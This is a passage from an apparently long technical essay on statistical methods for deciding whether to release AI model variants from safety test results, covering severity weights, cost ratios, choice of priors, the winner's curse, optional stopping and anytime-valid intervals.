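But this reversal depends on a single answer. Although A had no grave failures and the other variant had one, there is still about a 25% probability that A has the higher rate of grave failures. The more weight a developer puts on rare failures, the more the decision depends on a handful of items, so it helps to report the plain pass rate as well. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test of secure code writing by models, gives both a severity-weighted score and one in which every case counts equally.

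Small weights, by contrast, may hardly change the result. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) weighted errors by 3 for life-safety items, 2 for compliance items and 1 for general items, which changed the error rate by about 4%. Even if every error had been on a life-safety item, the weighted rate would have been only about 17% higher than the unweighted one, because most of the test's total weight was already on the more serious items. A developer who thinks a grave failure is 100 times as bad as a mild one can't express that with weights of 1 to 3.

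Severity is also harder to grade than pass or fail. When Wang checked answers that model graders had placed at the middle of the scale, about a third of the grades were too severe, compared with 14% for human raters. The ranking of models by severity changed a lot when Wang merged the scale's nine levels into seven or five. For a release decision, two or three clearly defined levels with human checks on the worst failures are probably more reliable than a fine scale.

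### Several metrics at once

A variant can become safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The developer then has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for each point of safety. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, describe a method for this kind of trade-off in experiments on Amazon's supply chain, where a policy might raise revenue but also require more investment. If $w_j$ is now the policy's unknown effect on metric $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the weight on that metric, the losses are

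$$-\sum_j\lambda_jw_j+c_1\ \text{for launching}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j\lambda_jw_j+c_0\ \text{for rolling back},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the costs of each action. The developer averages both over the posterior and takes the action with the smaller expected loss.

These formulas count the policy's effect twice, once as a gain from launching and once as a loss from rolling back. The rule is therefore to launch the policy when its weighted effect exceeds half the difference between $c_1$ and $c_0$. A developer who wants a one-point switching cost to require a one-point gain can drop the effect from one of the formulas.

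Because the loss is linear, only the posterior means affect the choice. Suppose B's answer rate on harmless requests is six percentage points lower than A's. B's posterior mean pass rate is 2.97 points higher, so B is the better choice if the developer values a point of safety at more than about two points of helpfulness. Ng and Imbens map the recommended decision over a range of trade-offs, so that people who disagree about the weights can see whether their disagreement changes the decision. In one of their two real experiments, the policy made both metrics worse, and no reasonable trade-off justified launching it. In the other, the decision depended on how much Amazon would invest for a better customer experience.

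They also suggest making a "guardrail" by giving a metric a very large weight, so that harm to it blocks a launch. This is a poor substitute for a safety bar. If child safety has 1,000 times the weight of helpfulness, an expected gain of 0.01 points in child safety justifies a ten-point loss of helpfulness. And a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a drop in child safety. With a bar, the developer can first rule out variants that are not safe enough and then make trade-offs among the rest.

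### Who sets the cost ratio?

The 20:1 ratio used for the safety bar and the weight of 20 for a grave failure are assumptions, so decisions based on them can look more precise than they are. Any fixed threshold also implies a ratio, however. A developer who ships whenever the probability of meeting the bar exceeds 95% is acting as if an unsafe release were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. *Bayesian Sequentially Monitored Multi-arm Experiments with Multiple Comparison Adjustments* (Correia, 2016) describes a rule for clinical trials, due to Cheng and Shen, that derives the ratio from an error limit instead. To limit the false positive rate to $\alpha$, the experimenter sets the loss ratio to $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 19 for a 5% limit.

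That reply is right, but it doesn't show that any particular explicit ratio is correct. The ratio a threshold implies also depends on the form of the loss. A 5% threshold implies 19:1 if the loss doesn't depend on the size of the mistake, and 102:1 in Tetenov's analysis, where larger mistakes bring larger losses.

The reply is more persuasive when a conventional threshold implies something nobody would defend. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a medical example in which a patient loses two-thirds of a year of life on average if a new treatment is wrongly adopted, and four years if it is wrongly rejected. A conventional test has a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second, so it guards more strongly against the less harmful error. The larger of its two expected losses is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 years. Swapping the error rates reduces that to 0.2 years.

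Ng and Imbens consider three sources for the numbers, all with problems:

- Managers can state the trade-offs themselves, but they may disagree.
- The developer can infer the trade-offs from past decisions. But there may be no set of weights that fits them all, and any past mistakes will carry over.
- A model can predict what each metric is worth in money, but often nobody can check the prediction.

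*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) infers a cost ratio from decisions that may be somewhat inconsistent. In its experiments, language models estimated the probability that a patient needed emergency care and decided whether to refer the patient. The paper then found the single cost ratio that best reproduced each model's decisions. A developer with records of its past release decisions, and of the probabilities it estimated at the time, could infer its own ratio in the same way.

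A concrete question can also help. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies are worth doing to find one serious cancer. An answer of ten means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, a ratio of 9:1. A developer can similarly ask how many safe variants it would hold back to avoid shipping one unsafe variant. Vickers and colleagues accept that the answers are subjective, and recommend checking the decision over a range of reasonable ratios. In the running example, a developer would hold B back whether it answered 10 or 100.

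The ratio also depends on who chooses it. A developer bears most of the loss from a delay, while users and third parties bear much of the harm from an unsafe release, so a developer will tend to choose a lower ratio than a regulator would. A developer can also wait for the results and then choose a ratio that allows release, such as 7:1, at which B would ship. To prevent this, the developer should commit to a ratio before testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* lists the cost ratio and the prior odds among the things developers should publish, which would let outsiders redo the decision with their own numbers.

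## How much does the prior matter when failures are rare?

A developer has to choose a prior as well as a cost ratio before testing. Every calculation so far has used a uniform prior, but a different prior can also change the decision, especially when a variant fails very few items.

The two parameters of a Beta prior act like passes and failures from an earlier test (*pseudo-counts*), so the uniform prior adds one of each. After 200 items, the extra pass makes almost no difference, but the extra failure can matter if the variant has failed few items. If it has failed 60, the prior raises its estimated failure rate from 30.0% to 30.2%. If it has failed one, the estimate doubles from 0.5% to 1.0%. If it has failed none, the prior alone raises the estimate from 0% to 0.5%.

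### How many passes in a row are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that a variant's failure rate is below 1%, and the variant hasn't failed an item yet. With a Beta($a$, 1) prior, the posterior after $n$ passes is Beta($a+n$, 1), and

$$P(\theta>0.99)=1-0.99^{\,a+n}.$$

This probability first exceeds 95% when $a+n$ is 299, so the uniform prior requires 298 passes. A Beta(99, 1) prior, which might suit a developer who expects about one failure in 100 items, requires 200. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common choice and puts more weight on pass rates near 0 and 100%. With this prior, the probability has no such simple formula, but calculated numerically, it first exceeds 95% after 191 passes.

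The last two columns of the table apply the same priors to the running example.

| Prior | Probability before testing that the failure rate is below 1% | Passes needed, with no failures | Probability that B meets a 95% safety bar | Expected loss of shipping B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 298 | 87.9% | 0.077 points |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6% | 191 | 91.0% | 0.069 points |
| Beta(99, 1) | 63% | 200 | 99.3% | 0.053 points |

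Jeffreys' prior requires slightly fewer passes than Beta(99, 1), even though it gives a low failure rate much less initial probability. Jeffreys' prior adds half a failure to the data, while Beta(99, 1) adds a whole one. When the test has produced no failures, that difference matters more than the 99 passes that Beta(99, 1) also adds.

Under any of these priors, a single real failure substantially increases the number of items required. The number rises from 298 to 472 under the uniform prior, and from 200 to 374 under Beta(99, 1).

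The choice between A and B is the same in every row, because B's expected loss stays below the 0.1-point tolerance. The decision to ship B based on the safety bar is much more sensitive to the prior. At a loss ratio of 10:1, B must have at least a 90.9% probability of meeting the bar, so it ships under Jeffreys' prior but not under the uniform prior, which adds half an imaginary failure more. Under Beta(99, 1), B would ship even at a ratio of 100:1.

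### Starting from a uniform prior

A uniform prior is rather informative when pass rates are near 100%. It assigns only a 1% probability to failure rates below 1%, where many developers would expect a safety-trained model to be. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior throughout for the usual reason, that it lets the data determine the result. They accept that a more informative prior can give tighter error bars, but warn that the right one is rarely known and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias.

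Weak priors predicted better than strong ones in a recent test on sparse AI evaluations. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how AI systems would do on benchmark items after seeing between 0 and 31 of their results. They took the prior's mean from 17.7 million public responses and varied how many observations the prior was worth. They scored predictions by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Over 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, a prior worth two observations scored 0.200, compared with 0.209 for eight and 0.229 for 32.

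The public data didn't improve the prior's mean either. Setting the mean to 50%, which makes the prior uniform, scored 0.1996, while the fitted mean scored 0.2003. This is only limited evidence against informative priors. For 46 of the 79 pairings, there wasn't enough data on the particular model, so the method used an overall average very close to 50%. The benchmarks also covered many kinds of tasks, so we can infer little from them about a prior built from close relatives of the model under test. Finally, squared error barely distinguishes a failure rate of 0.25% from one of 0.5%, a difference that can matter a great deal for a safety decision.

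### Using an earlier version's record

An earlier version of the same model is a more relevant source for the prior. Suppose it passed 950 of 1,000 items. If we counted all 1,000 at full weight, they would outweigh a new test of 200 items, and we would be assuming that the new variant is as safe as the old one. That assumption is dangerous because even fine-tuning unrelated to safety can break safety behaviour that earlier training put in place.

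The developer can instead discount the old results. If each old answer counts as a fifth of a new one, the prior is Beta(190, 10). In the running example, this prior pulls both variants' posterior means towards 95% and halves the gap between them, from 3.0 points to 1.5. The expected loss of shipping B rises from 0.077 to about 0.12 points, so testing continues.

No discount is obviously correct, and a fixed one gives the old record the same weight even when the new results contradict it. Schultzberg and Frånberg mention a remedy, which is to mix the informative prior with a much flatter one and let the data shift the weight between them. If a developer gives 90% of the weight to Beta(190, 10) and 10% to the uniform prior, and the new variant fails 6 of 200 items, the uniform prior's weight drops below 1% and the old record counts almost fully. If the variant fails 30 items instead, that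 weight rises to about 82% and the old record loses most of its influence. This method seems well suited to fine-tunes, which usually change safety a little but occasionally make it much worse.

Even a small doubt that a new version is as safe as the old one can greatly increase the testing it needs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give an example in which version A of a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality. Given strong prior evidence of its safety, that is enough for 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than a human driver's. If the assessors are certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no road testing. If they are 99% confident, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, compared with A's 69 million.

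Two things explain why that last figure seems so extreme despite A's record and the assessors' favourable opinion of B. The assessors had strong evidence about A's design before it drove anywhere, but for B they have only the belief that it is probably no worse. The calculation also uses the least favourable case that fits their beliefs, in which A is excellent and B is worse than A.

### Fitting a prior to past comparisons

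A developer with enough past results can estimate the prior from them, a method called *empirical Bayes*. Suppose many past variants each answered 200 items, and their observed pass rates had a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 2.0 points for the true pass rates. The Beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is roughly Beta(115, 6), so the prior counts as much as about 121 test items.

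Schultzberg and Frånberg studied how many past experiments are needed to fit a prior in A/B testing. Their prior for the difference between two versions has two unknowns: the share of changes with no effect, and the spread of the other effects. In their simulations, the estimates of both stabilized at around 200 past experiments, but the error rates of the resulting decisions came close to those under the true prior after only 30 to 50. Measuring more things in each experiment doesn't make up for having few experiments, because results from the same experiment are correlated. They advise teams with too few past experiments not to use a fitted prior.

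Few developers will have 200 comparable safety comparisons, and those they have may be unrepresentative. When Schultzberg and Frånberg fitted the prior only to past experiments that showed a significant improvement, the fitted prior implied that nearly every change works. Using that prior, they found a false effect in about 20% of experiments with no real effect, compared with about 7% under the true prior. Adding more past experiments did not change the 20% rate. A developer that keeps full test results only for the variants it released would have the same problem.

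Mixing in results from elsewhere can be just as harmful. In another simulation, the history included a second programme in which changes had larger and more frequent effects. The mean squared error of the estimated effects was almost four times as large as with the true prior, and larger than with a standard frequentist method that used no prior. A developer should therefore be wary of combining, say, jailbreak tests with tests of ordinary harmful requests.

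### Why related variants shouldn't have independent priors

Bowyer and colleagues compare two models by giving each its own uniform prior, and the running example does the same. Under these independent priors, the two pass rates differ by 33 percentage points on average. A gap that large might be reasonable for two unrelated models on an unfamiliar test, but two checkpoints of one base model share almost all their training and will usually be much closer.

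Independent priors also waste information. If A passes 94% of items, B is unlikely to pass only 60%, yet under independent priors A's results don't affect the estimate for B. A *hierarchical* prior fixes this by assuming that the variants' pass rates vary around a common, unknown average.

For two variants, it is simpler to put a prior on the difference. Suppose the developer expects the difference to be around zero with a standard deviation of two points. The test shows B ahead by 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.07 points. Treating both distributions as normal, the posterior mean of the difference is

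$$3.0\times\frac{2^2}{2^2+2.07^2}\approx1.45\text{ points}.$$

The probability that B is better falls from 92% to 84%. The expected loss of shipping B rises to roughly 0.12 points, above the tolerance. Much of B's apparent lead was probably luck, and the independent priors did not correct for it.

A tighter prior can also reduce testing. If the developer expected differences of only about 0.2 points, the expected loss from shipping either variant would be 0.08 points before any items were tested, and the rule would stop there. Stopping is sensible if the variants are that similar, but it could let the developer ship a variant with a broken refusal mechanism. The prior on the difference should give some probability to a large drop, perhaps through the same kind of mixture used for an earlier version's record.

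### What a wrong prior does to the tolerance

If the prior is right, the average loss over many decisions stays within the developer's tolerance, but it can exceed that tolerance if the prior is wrong.

Maharaj and colleagues checked this with 5,000 simulated tests. In each test, they drew a page's true conversion rate from Beta(100, 100), which has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and compared the page with a fixed baseline of 50%. They applied the expected-loss stopping rule at up to 1,000 looks. The average loss equaled the tolerance when they used Beta(100, 100) as the prior, but exceeded it when they used a uniform prior.

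The test stops too early under the uniform prior for much the same reason as in the previous calculation. If true rates rarely leave the range from 43% to 57%, a rate of 60% after 100 visitors is probably a lucky start. The correct prior pulls the estimate most of the way back towards 50%, but under the uniform prior the page seems to have a clear lead.

The simulation had one uncertain rate, in the middle of the scale, whereas a safety comparison has two near the top, so the excess loss could be larger or smaller. There would probably still be an excess, because the combination of close variants and a flat prior caused it in the simulation. In the running example, a developer who trusted the uniform priors would expect to lose 0.077 points on average by shipping B. If the prior with a two-point standard deviation were right, the average loss would be about 0.12 points.

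### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

Zhao and colleagues object to using complete priors. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90% confident that a system meets its design target, but no grounds for choosing a full Beta distribution, whose exact shape can decide the result when there are no failures. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, they then use the one that gives the least favourable answer.

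Suppose an assessor has confidence $q$ that the failure rate is no higher than a target $g$, and wants to show that it is below a limit $u$. After $n$ passes and no failures, the worst prior puts all of $q$ exactly at $g$ and everything else at $u$. Any other placement would make the passes count for more. The posterior probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

$$\frac{q(1-g)^n}{q(1-g)^n+(1-q)(1-u)^n}.$$

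For the 1% limit and a target of 0.1%, this gives the following numbers of passes for 95% confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the failure rate is at most 0.1% | Passes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The uniform prior required 298 tests, so the conservative method can need fewer tests if the assessor starts with strong evidence. It still requires judgement, since the number of tests varies almost sevenfold with $q$, but a single stated confidence is easier to challenge than the shape of a prior distribution.

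The saving disappears with the first failure. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence and is certain that the failure rate is at least 0.01%, one failure raises the requirement from 83 items to 539, more than the 472 under the uniform prior. If the assessor can't rule out a failure rate of exactly zero, no number of passes is enough after a failure, because the worst prior puts the entire 90% at zero and the failure proves that the rate isn't zero.

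In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much more testing this caution requires. They asked how many failure-free requests a program must handle before there is a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be failure-free. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then divided the possible failure rates into three ranges and kept only the probability that the uniform prior assigns to each range. The worst prior consistent with those three probabilities requires 46,861 requests, about ten times as many. The whole increase comes from leaving open how the probability is spread within each range.

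The amount of testing needed under a worst-case prior may be justified for a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, but a developer with a few hundred graded answers can't do that much. The worst-case prior is more useful to such a developer as a check. If a variant clears the safety bar even under the worst prior consistent with the evidence, nobody needs to argue about the prior. If it clears the bar only under a particular prior, the developer should be able to defend that choice. The check has to be repeated for each claim, because the worst-case prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another.

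### The winner's curse

The prior also affects how much to trust the winning variant's score. If four variants all have a true pass rate of 95% and answer 200 items each, the highest score will average about 96.5% through luck alone. With 16 variants, it will average about 97.5%. This is called the *winner's curse*, and it happens because choosing the highest of several noisy scores also selects for good luck, which makes the winner's score too high on average.

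Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the effect inflated the top scores on 14 public benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of only 0.8 points.

A uniform prior does almost nothing about this, because it lowers a score of 97% by about half a point whether the variant was the best of two or the best of 50. A shared prior pulls each variant towards the group's average instead, an adjustment called *shrinkage*. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the true pass rates and $e$ is the standard error of each score, the variant keeps only a fraction

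$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

of its observed lead over the average. Suppose the best of four variants scores 97%, their average is 95%, and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of one point. With 200 items $e$ is about 1.5 points, so the fraction is about 0.3 and the estimate for the winner drops to 95.6%. The winner still leads, but shrinkage can easily move it below a safety bar that its raw score had cleared.

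If the shared prior is exactly right, the developer doesn't need to correct any further for the selection. In practice, the developer has to estimate $s$, often from a handful of variants. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested how well this works when language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and they compared scores on a small selection set with scores on separate items. With 16 selection items, the winners' average lead over their siblings was 5.0 points too large. Shrinkage reduced the error in that average to no more than 0.6 points.

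Individual estimates were much less reliable. Hu and Tang also used a prior from a pilot study to predict how much the first accepted rewrite's measured gain would exceed its real gain. With 16 items, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the actual overstatement averaged 9.1. In one setting, however, the prediction was 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9, and in another the prediction was 7.0 and the actual overstatement was 12.9. Some of that difference is noise, because each setting had only four to six cases. But a developer makes one release decision at a time, so a correction that is right on average may be badly wrong for the variant in question. Better estimates also did not lead to better choices. Over whole runs, a rule that accepted a rewrite only if its shrunken gain was positive did no better than keeping whatever scored highest.

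Xu and colleagues correct for the winner's curse without a prior. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average excess, scaled to account for the smaller sample. To check the method, they picked winners on one half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half, and the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method may do less well on a safety test with only a few failures, because resampling can't produce a kind of failure that never occurred.

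The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new items and use only those results to judge it against the safety bar, so that luck in the first round doesn't affect the second score. The new test still needs enough items to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that 64 new items removed the average bias in the measured improvement but left individual estimates off by about six points, twice the gap between A and B.

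## Can one keep looking and stop as soon as the expected loss is small?

Choosing when to stop testing can select for luck, just as choosing the best of several variants does. A developer who recomputes the expected loss after every ten items of a 200-item test has 20 chances to stop, and a lucky run for either variant could end the test at any of them. Statisticians use the term *optional stopping* for deciding when to stop based on the results so far.

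Optional stopping is a well-known error in conventional significance testing. If two variants are equally safe, a developer who stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5% will find a "difference" in more than 5% of tests, and with no limit on the number of looks, will eventually find one every time. Stucchio's claim that a tester can safely stop early when there is a clear winner assumes that the expected-loss rule doesn't have this problem. Bayesian statisticians disagree about whether it does, mostly because they have different guarantees in mind.

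### Why the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule

The Bayesian argument for looking freely is that the posterior doesn't depend on why testing stopped. The probability of a particular sequence of 194 passes and six failures is $\theta^{194}(1-\theta)^6$, whether the developer planned to run 200 items, planned to stop at the sixth failure, or ran out of money. The decision to stop depends on the results and not directly on $\theta$, so its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule, and B's posterior is Beta(195, 7) in all three cases. A p-value does depend on the plan, because it counts results that could have happened but didn't.

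*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (Deng, Lu and Chen, 2016) gives a theorem on what this guarantees in practice. Suppose half of all changes have a real effect, and a tester stops each test as soon as the odds of a real effect reach 9 to 1. Nine in ten of the tests that stop at those odds then involve a real effect, even if the tester looked after every observation.

In a very large number of simulated tests, for every test without a real effect that reaches odds of 9 to 1 in favor of one, there are on average nine tests with a real effect and the same results so far. The stopping rule depends only on those results, so all ten stop at the same point and the ratio stays at nine to one.

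Deng and colleagues checked this with 100,000 simulated tests of up to 100 observations. Early stopping raised the share of no-effect tests with a false finding from 1.8% to 6.0%, but it also raised the share of real effects found from 46.5% to 59.9%. With early stopping, 9% of all findings were false, up from 3.7% with a fixed sample but still within the 10% limit implied by odds of 9 to 1. Tests that could stop early needed about 55 observations on average.

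The same argument applies to the expected-loss rule. When testing stops, the posterior expected loss is below 0.1 points. If true pass rates follow the prior, the average loss over all tests with the same results equals their posterior expected loss, so the average over all stopped tests is also below 0.1 points. This is why the average loss in Maharaj and colleagues' simulation matched the tolerance under the correct prior.

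The guarantee requires the tester to use all the data and to decide without knowing later results. Deng and colleagues warn against searching the data from an inconclusive test for an earlier point at which it could have stopped. They also warn against modifying and retesting a feature until one test succeeds, then counting only that test's data. A developer who keeps fine-tuning a model until some variant passes, then reports only that variant's results, makes the same mistake.

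### An average over the prior

The theorem also requires the prior to be right, and de Heide and Grünwald (2018) object in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that few people believe their priors literally. One of their examples is Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which makes a rate within one point of 0 or 100% about ten times as likely as a rate between 49% and 51%. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald offered the bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most turned it down.

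If a prior is only a convenient default, an average over it may not mean much. De Heide and Grünwald therefore also want the stated odds to be roughly right for particular plausible true values, which they call *strong calibration*. In one simulation, two groups had true rates of either 50% each or 45% and 55%, and a default Bayes factor gave the odds that the groups differed. With 100 people per group, the stated odds roughly matched the actual ones without early stopping, but not with optional stopping. In a smaller version of the experiment, they matched again when the true rates came from the prior.

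Another problem with Jeffreys' prior is that it depends on the stopping rule. If the developer tests a fixed number of items, the prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). If the developer stops after a fixed number of failures, it is Beta(0.5, 0), which is not a valid probability distribution because it integrates to infinity. The two priors differ by half an imaginary failure, which can change a decision based on the safety bar.

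The uniform prior is the same under every stopping rule, so it avoids this second problem but not the first. Both sides of the dispute are mathematically correct. A developer whose prior comes from a good record of similar variants can check the results as often as it likes and still expect its average loss to stay within the tolerance. This isn't assured if the developer uses uniform priors for convenience, and checking often makes the results more sensitive to the choice of prior.

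### When the variants are equally safe

Independent uniform priors assign zero probability to the two pass rates being exactly equal, so we can't learn how the rule behaves in that case by averaging over those priors. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated it. They drew normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 for versions A and B, with B either equal to A or better by 0.2. According to their appendix, they ran 10,000 simulations and checked the results after every 50 observations per version, up to 5,000.

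| Stopping rule | B declared the winner when the versions are equal | B declared the winner when it is better | Average observations per version when B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(B beats A) above 95% | 30.3% | 100% | 185 |
| Expected loss below 0.02 | 49.9% | 95.4% | 85 |
| Bayes factor above 20, expecting effects of about 0.2 | 1.9% | 100% | 502 |
| Bayes factor above 20, expecting effects of about 0.4 | 1.6% | 100% | 525 |

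The averages in the last column leave out tests that never stopped. With the flat prior in this simulation, stopping when P(B beats A) exceeds 95% is the same rule as the conventional mistake of stopping when a one-sided p-value drops below 5%, so the two have exactly the same false positive rate.

The expected-loss rule has an even higher rate because it doesn't require evidence of a difference, only that the average loss from a wrong choice be small. At the first look, B qualifies with a lead of about 0.9 standard errors, which corresponds to an 82% probability that it is better. If neither version builds up a lead, the posterior narrows until a tiny lead is enough. The rule always ends by choosing the version that is ahead, which is B half the time when the two are equal. Taking 350 observations of each version and choosing the leader gave almost the same rate, 50.1%.

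The 49.9% is harmless to a developer who cares only about lost points of pass rate, because choosing between equally safe variants loses none. This no longer holds if replacing a model carries a loss of its own.

The expected-loss rule also fails if anyone reads "B won" as evidence that B is safer. Suppose 70% of new variants are exactly as safe as the model they would replace, and the other 30% are safer by the amount in the simulation. With the rates in the table, 55% of the winners under the expected-loss rule would be no safer than the models they replaced, compared with about 4% under the Bayes factor rule. A developer could defend releasing those variants as a sensible choice, but would be wrong to claim that they were safer.

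These figures come from normal data, not from pass/fail results near 100%. At a pass rate of 95%, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the simulated improvement corresponds to 4.4 points and the tolerance to 0.44 points. By symmetry, the 50% figure should carry over to equally safe variants if testing always continues to a decision. But with a tolerance of 0.1 points and only a few hundred items, many tests would run out of items before reaching a decision, so the rule would declare B the winner less often.

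### Stopping on a Bayes factor

The Bayes factor rule has few false positives because it compares two hypotheses, that the variants are equal and that they differ, and stops only when the data strongly favour a difference. After each result, the tester multiplies the Bayes factor by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the probability of result $x$ if there is no difference and $q$ is its probability if there is one. If there really is no difference, the average of this multiplier is

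$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_x q(x)=1.$$

On average, then, the Bayes factor stays where it is. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If gamblers start with one dollar, can't go into debt and stop when they reach 20, at most one in 20 can succeed, because otherwise their average wealth would exceed a dollar. *Ville's inequality* is the general form of this limit. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

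$$P(\text{the Bayes factor ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha\quad\text{if there is no difference.}$$

A threshold of 20 therefore limits false positives to 5%, however often the tester checks the results. The rates in the simulation were even lower, partly because it counted false findings that B is better but not false findings that A is better.

For two pass rates with uniform priors, Maharaj and colleagues give a Bayes factor that needs only beta functions. With $s$ for passes and $f$ for failures,

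$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{\mathrm{B}(1+s_A,\,1+f_A)\;\mathrm{B}(1+s_B,\,1+f_B)}{\mathrm{B}(1+s_A+s_B,\,1+f_A+f_B)}.$$

In the running example the Bayes factor is 0.14, so the data favour equal pass rates by about 7 to 1. Yet with the same uniform priors, the probability that B beats A was 92.2%. That probability is calculated on the assumption that the rates differ, whereas the Bayes factor compares that assumption with the hypothesis that they are equal. The Bayes factor favours equal rates here because a gap of three points is much closer to zero than to 33 points, the average gap under the uniform priors.

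A more realistic prior, under which the developer expects differences with a standard deviation of two points, changes the Bayes factor to about 1.2, which is hardly evidence either way. With the uniform priors, A would have to fail 24 items to B's six before the Bayes factor passed 20, whereas the expected-loss rule stopped when A had failed only 12.

Ville's inequality also doesn't fully apply to this formula. The argument above needs one definite value of $p(x)$, but "the variants are equal" doesn't specify their shared pass rate. For the first pair of answers, the Bayes factor is 3/4 if A and B get the same result and 3/2 if they don't. If both variants have a pass rate of 50%, their results differ half the time and the Bayes factor averages 1.125, which biases the test towards a false finding. At 95% it averages 0.82, which is conservative.

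That is reassuring for safety tests, but it covers only the first look. In simulations by Maharaj and colleagues of two pages with the same 10% conversion rate, this Bayes factor kept false positives well under control. But de Heide and Grünwald list the default Bayes factors for such tables among those with no general protection against optional stopping. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021) show in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* that the standard versions they examined lack the property required for this protection.

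Turner and colleagues offer an exact replacement. Before each pair of answers, the developer guesses a pass rate for each variant. The multiplier is the probability of the two results under those guesses, divided by their probability if both variants had the average of the two guessed rates. If the variants have the same pass rate, the multiplier averages at most 1, whatever that rate is. Bad guesses make the test slower to find a real difference but don't affect its guarantee.

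With guesses of 94% and 97%, the multiplier is 1.35 when only A fails and 0.66 when only B fails. The product over the whole running example is about 2.9, far below 20, even though the guesses match the observed rates exactly, so twelve failures for A against six for B are not strong evidence that B is safer.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A *confidence sequence* gives the developer an interval after every item, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value only when the sample size is fixed in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this probability may therefore be lower when an evaluator stops as soon as the estimate looks precise enough.

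The simplest construction divides the 5% error probability among all possible looks. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to research on the internal workings of models, look $n$ gets a share proportional to $1/n^2$, so the shares add up to 5% even if testing never ends. The half-width of the interval after $n$ observations is

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\times0.05}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

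At 200 items this comes to 19 points, which is useless for a variant that passes 97%. Part of the problem is that the formula doesn't account for results varying much less near 100% than near 50%.

The developer can do much better by inverting a Bayes factor. This means comparing each candidate pass rate with a uniform prior over all rates and keeping every candidate that the data don't reject at 20 to 1. Ville's inequality applies exactly because each candidate is a single value. The resulting interval for B runs from 90.5% to 99.6%. It is nearly twice as wide as the ordinary Beta interval, 93.6% to 98.6%, because it allows the developer to look at any time. For the difference between two pass rates, *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) extends Turner and colleagues' method in a similar way.

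Confidence sequences also show how much peeking matters in practice. Maharaj and colleagues reanalysed 2,089 real A/B tests from Adobe's platform. A conventional test with repeated looks found a significant difference in 901 of them, but about a third of those differences were not significant with a confidence sequence. Some of these may still have been real, since a confidence sequence needs two to three times as many observations as a fixed-size test to detect the same effect equally often.

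### Planning the looks in advance

Most developers know roughly how many items they can test, so they don't need a method that allows unlimited looks. They can use a *group-sequential* design, in which they set the maximum sample size and a schedule for dividing the 5% error probability among the looks. In the common O'Brien-Fleming version, the test stops early only if one variant has a very large lead, and the threshold at the final look is only slightly stricter than in a conventional test.

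Schultzberg and Frånberg compared these methods in a second simulation, again with normally distributed data and a real improvement of 0.2, but with at most 1,000 observations per version. They checked the Bayes factor and confidence sequence rules after every pair of observations.

| Method | False positives | Real improvements found | Average observations per version when found | Typical error in the estimated improvement |
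|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, 14 looks | 5.1% | 99.6% | 430 | 0.08 |
| Confidence sequence | 1.3% | 95.5% | 392 | 0.13 |
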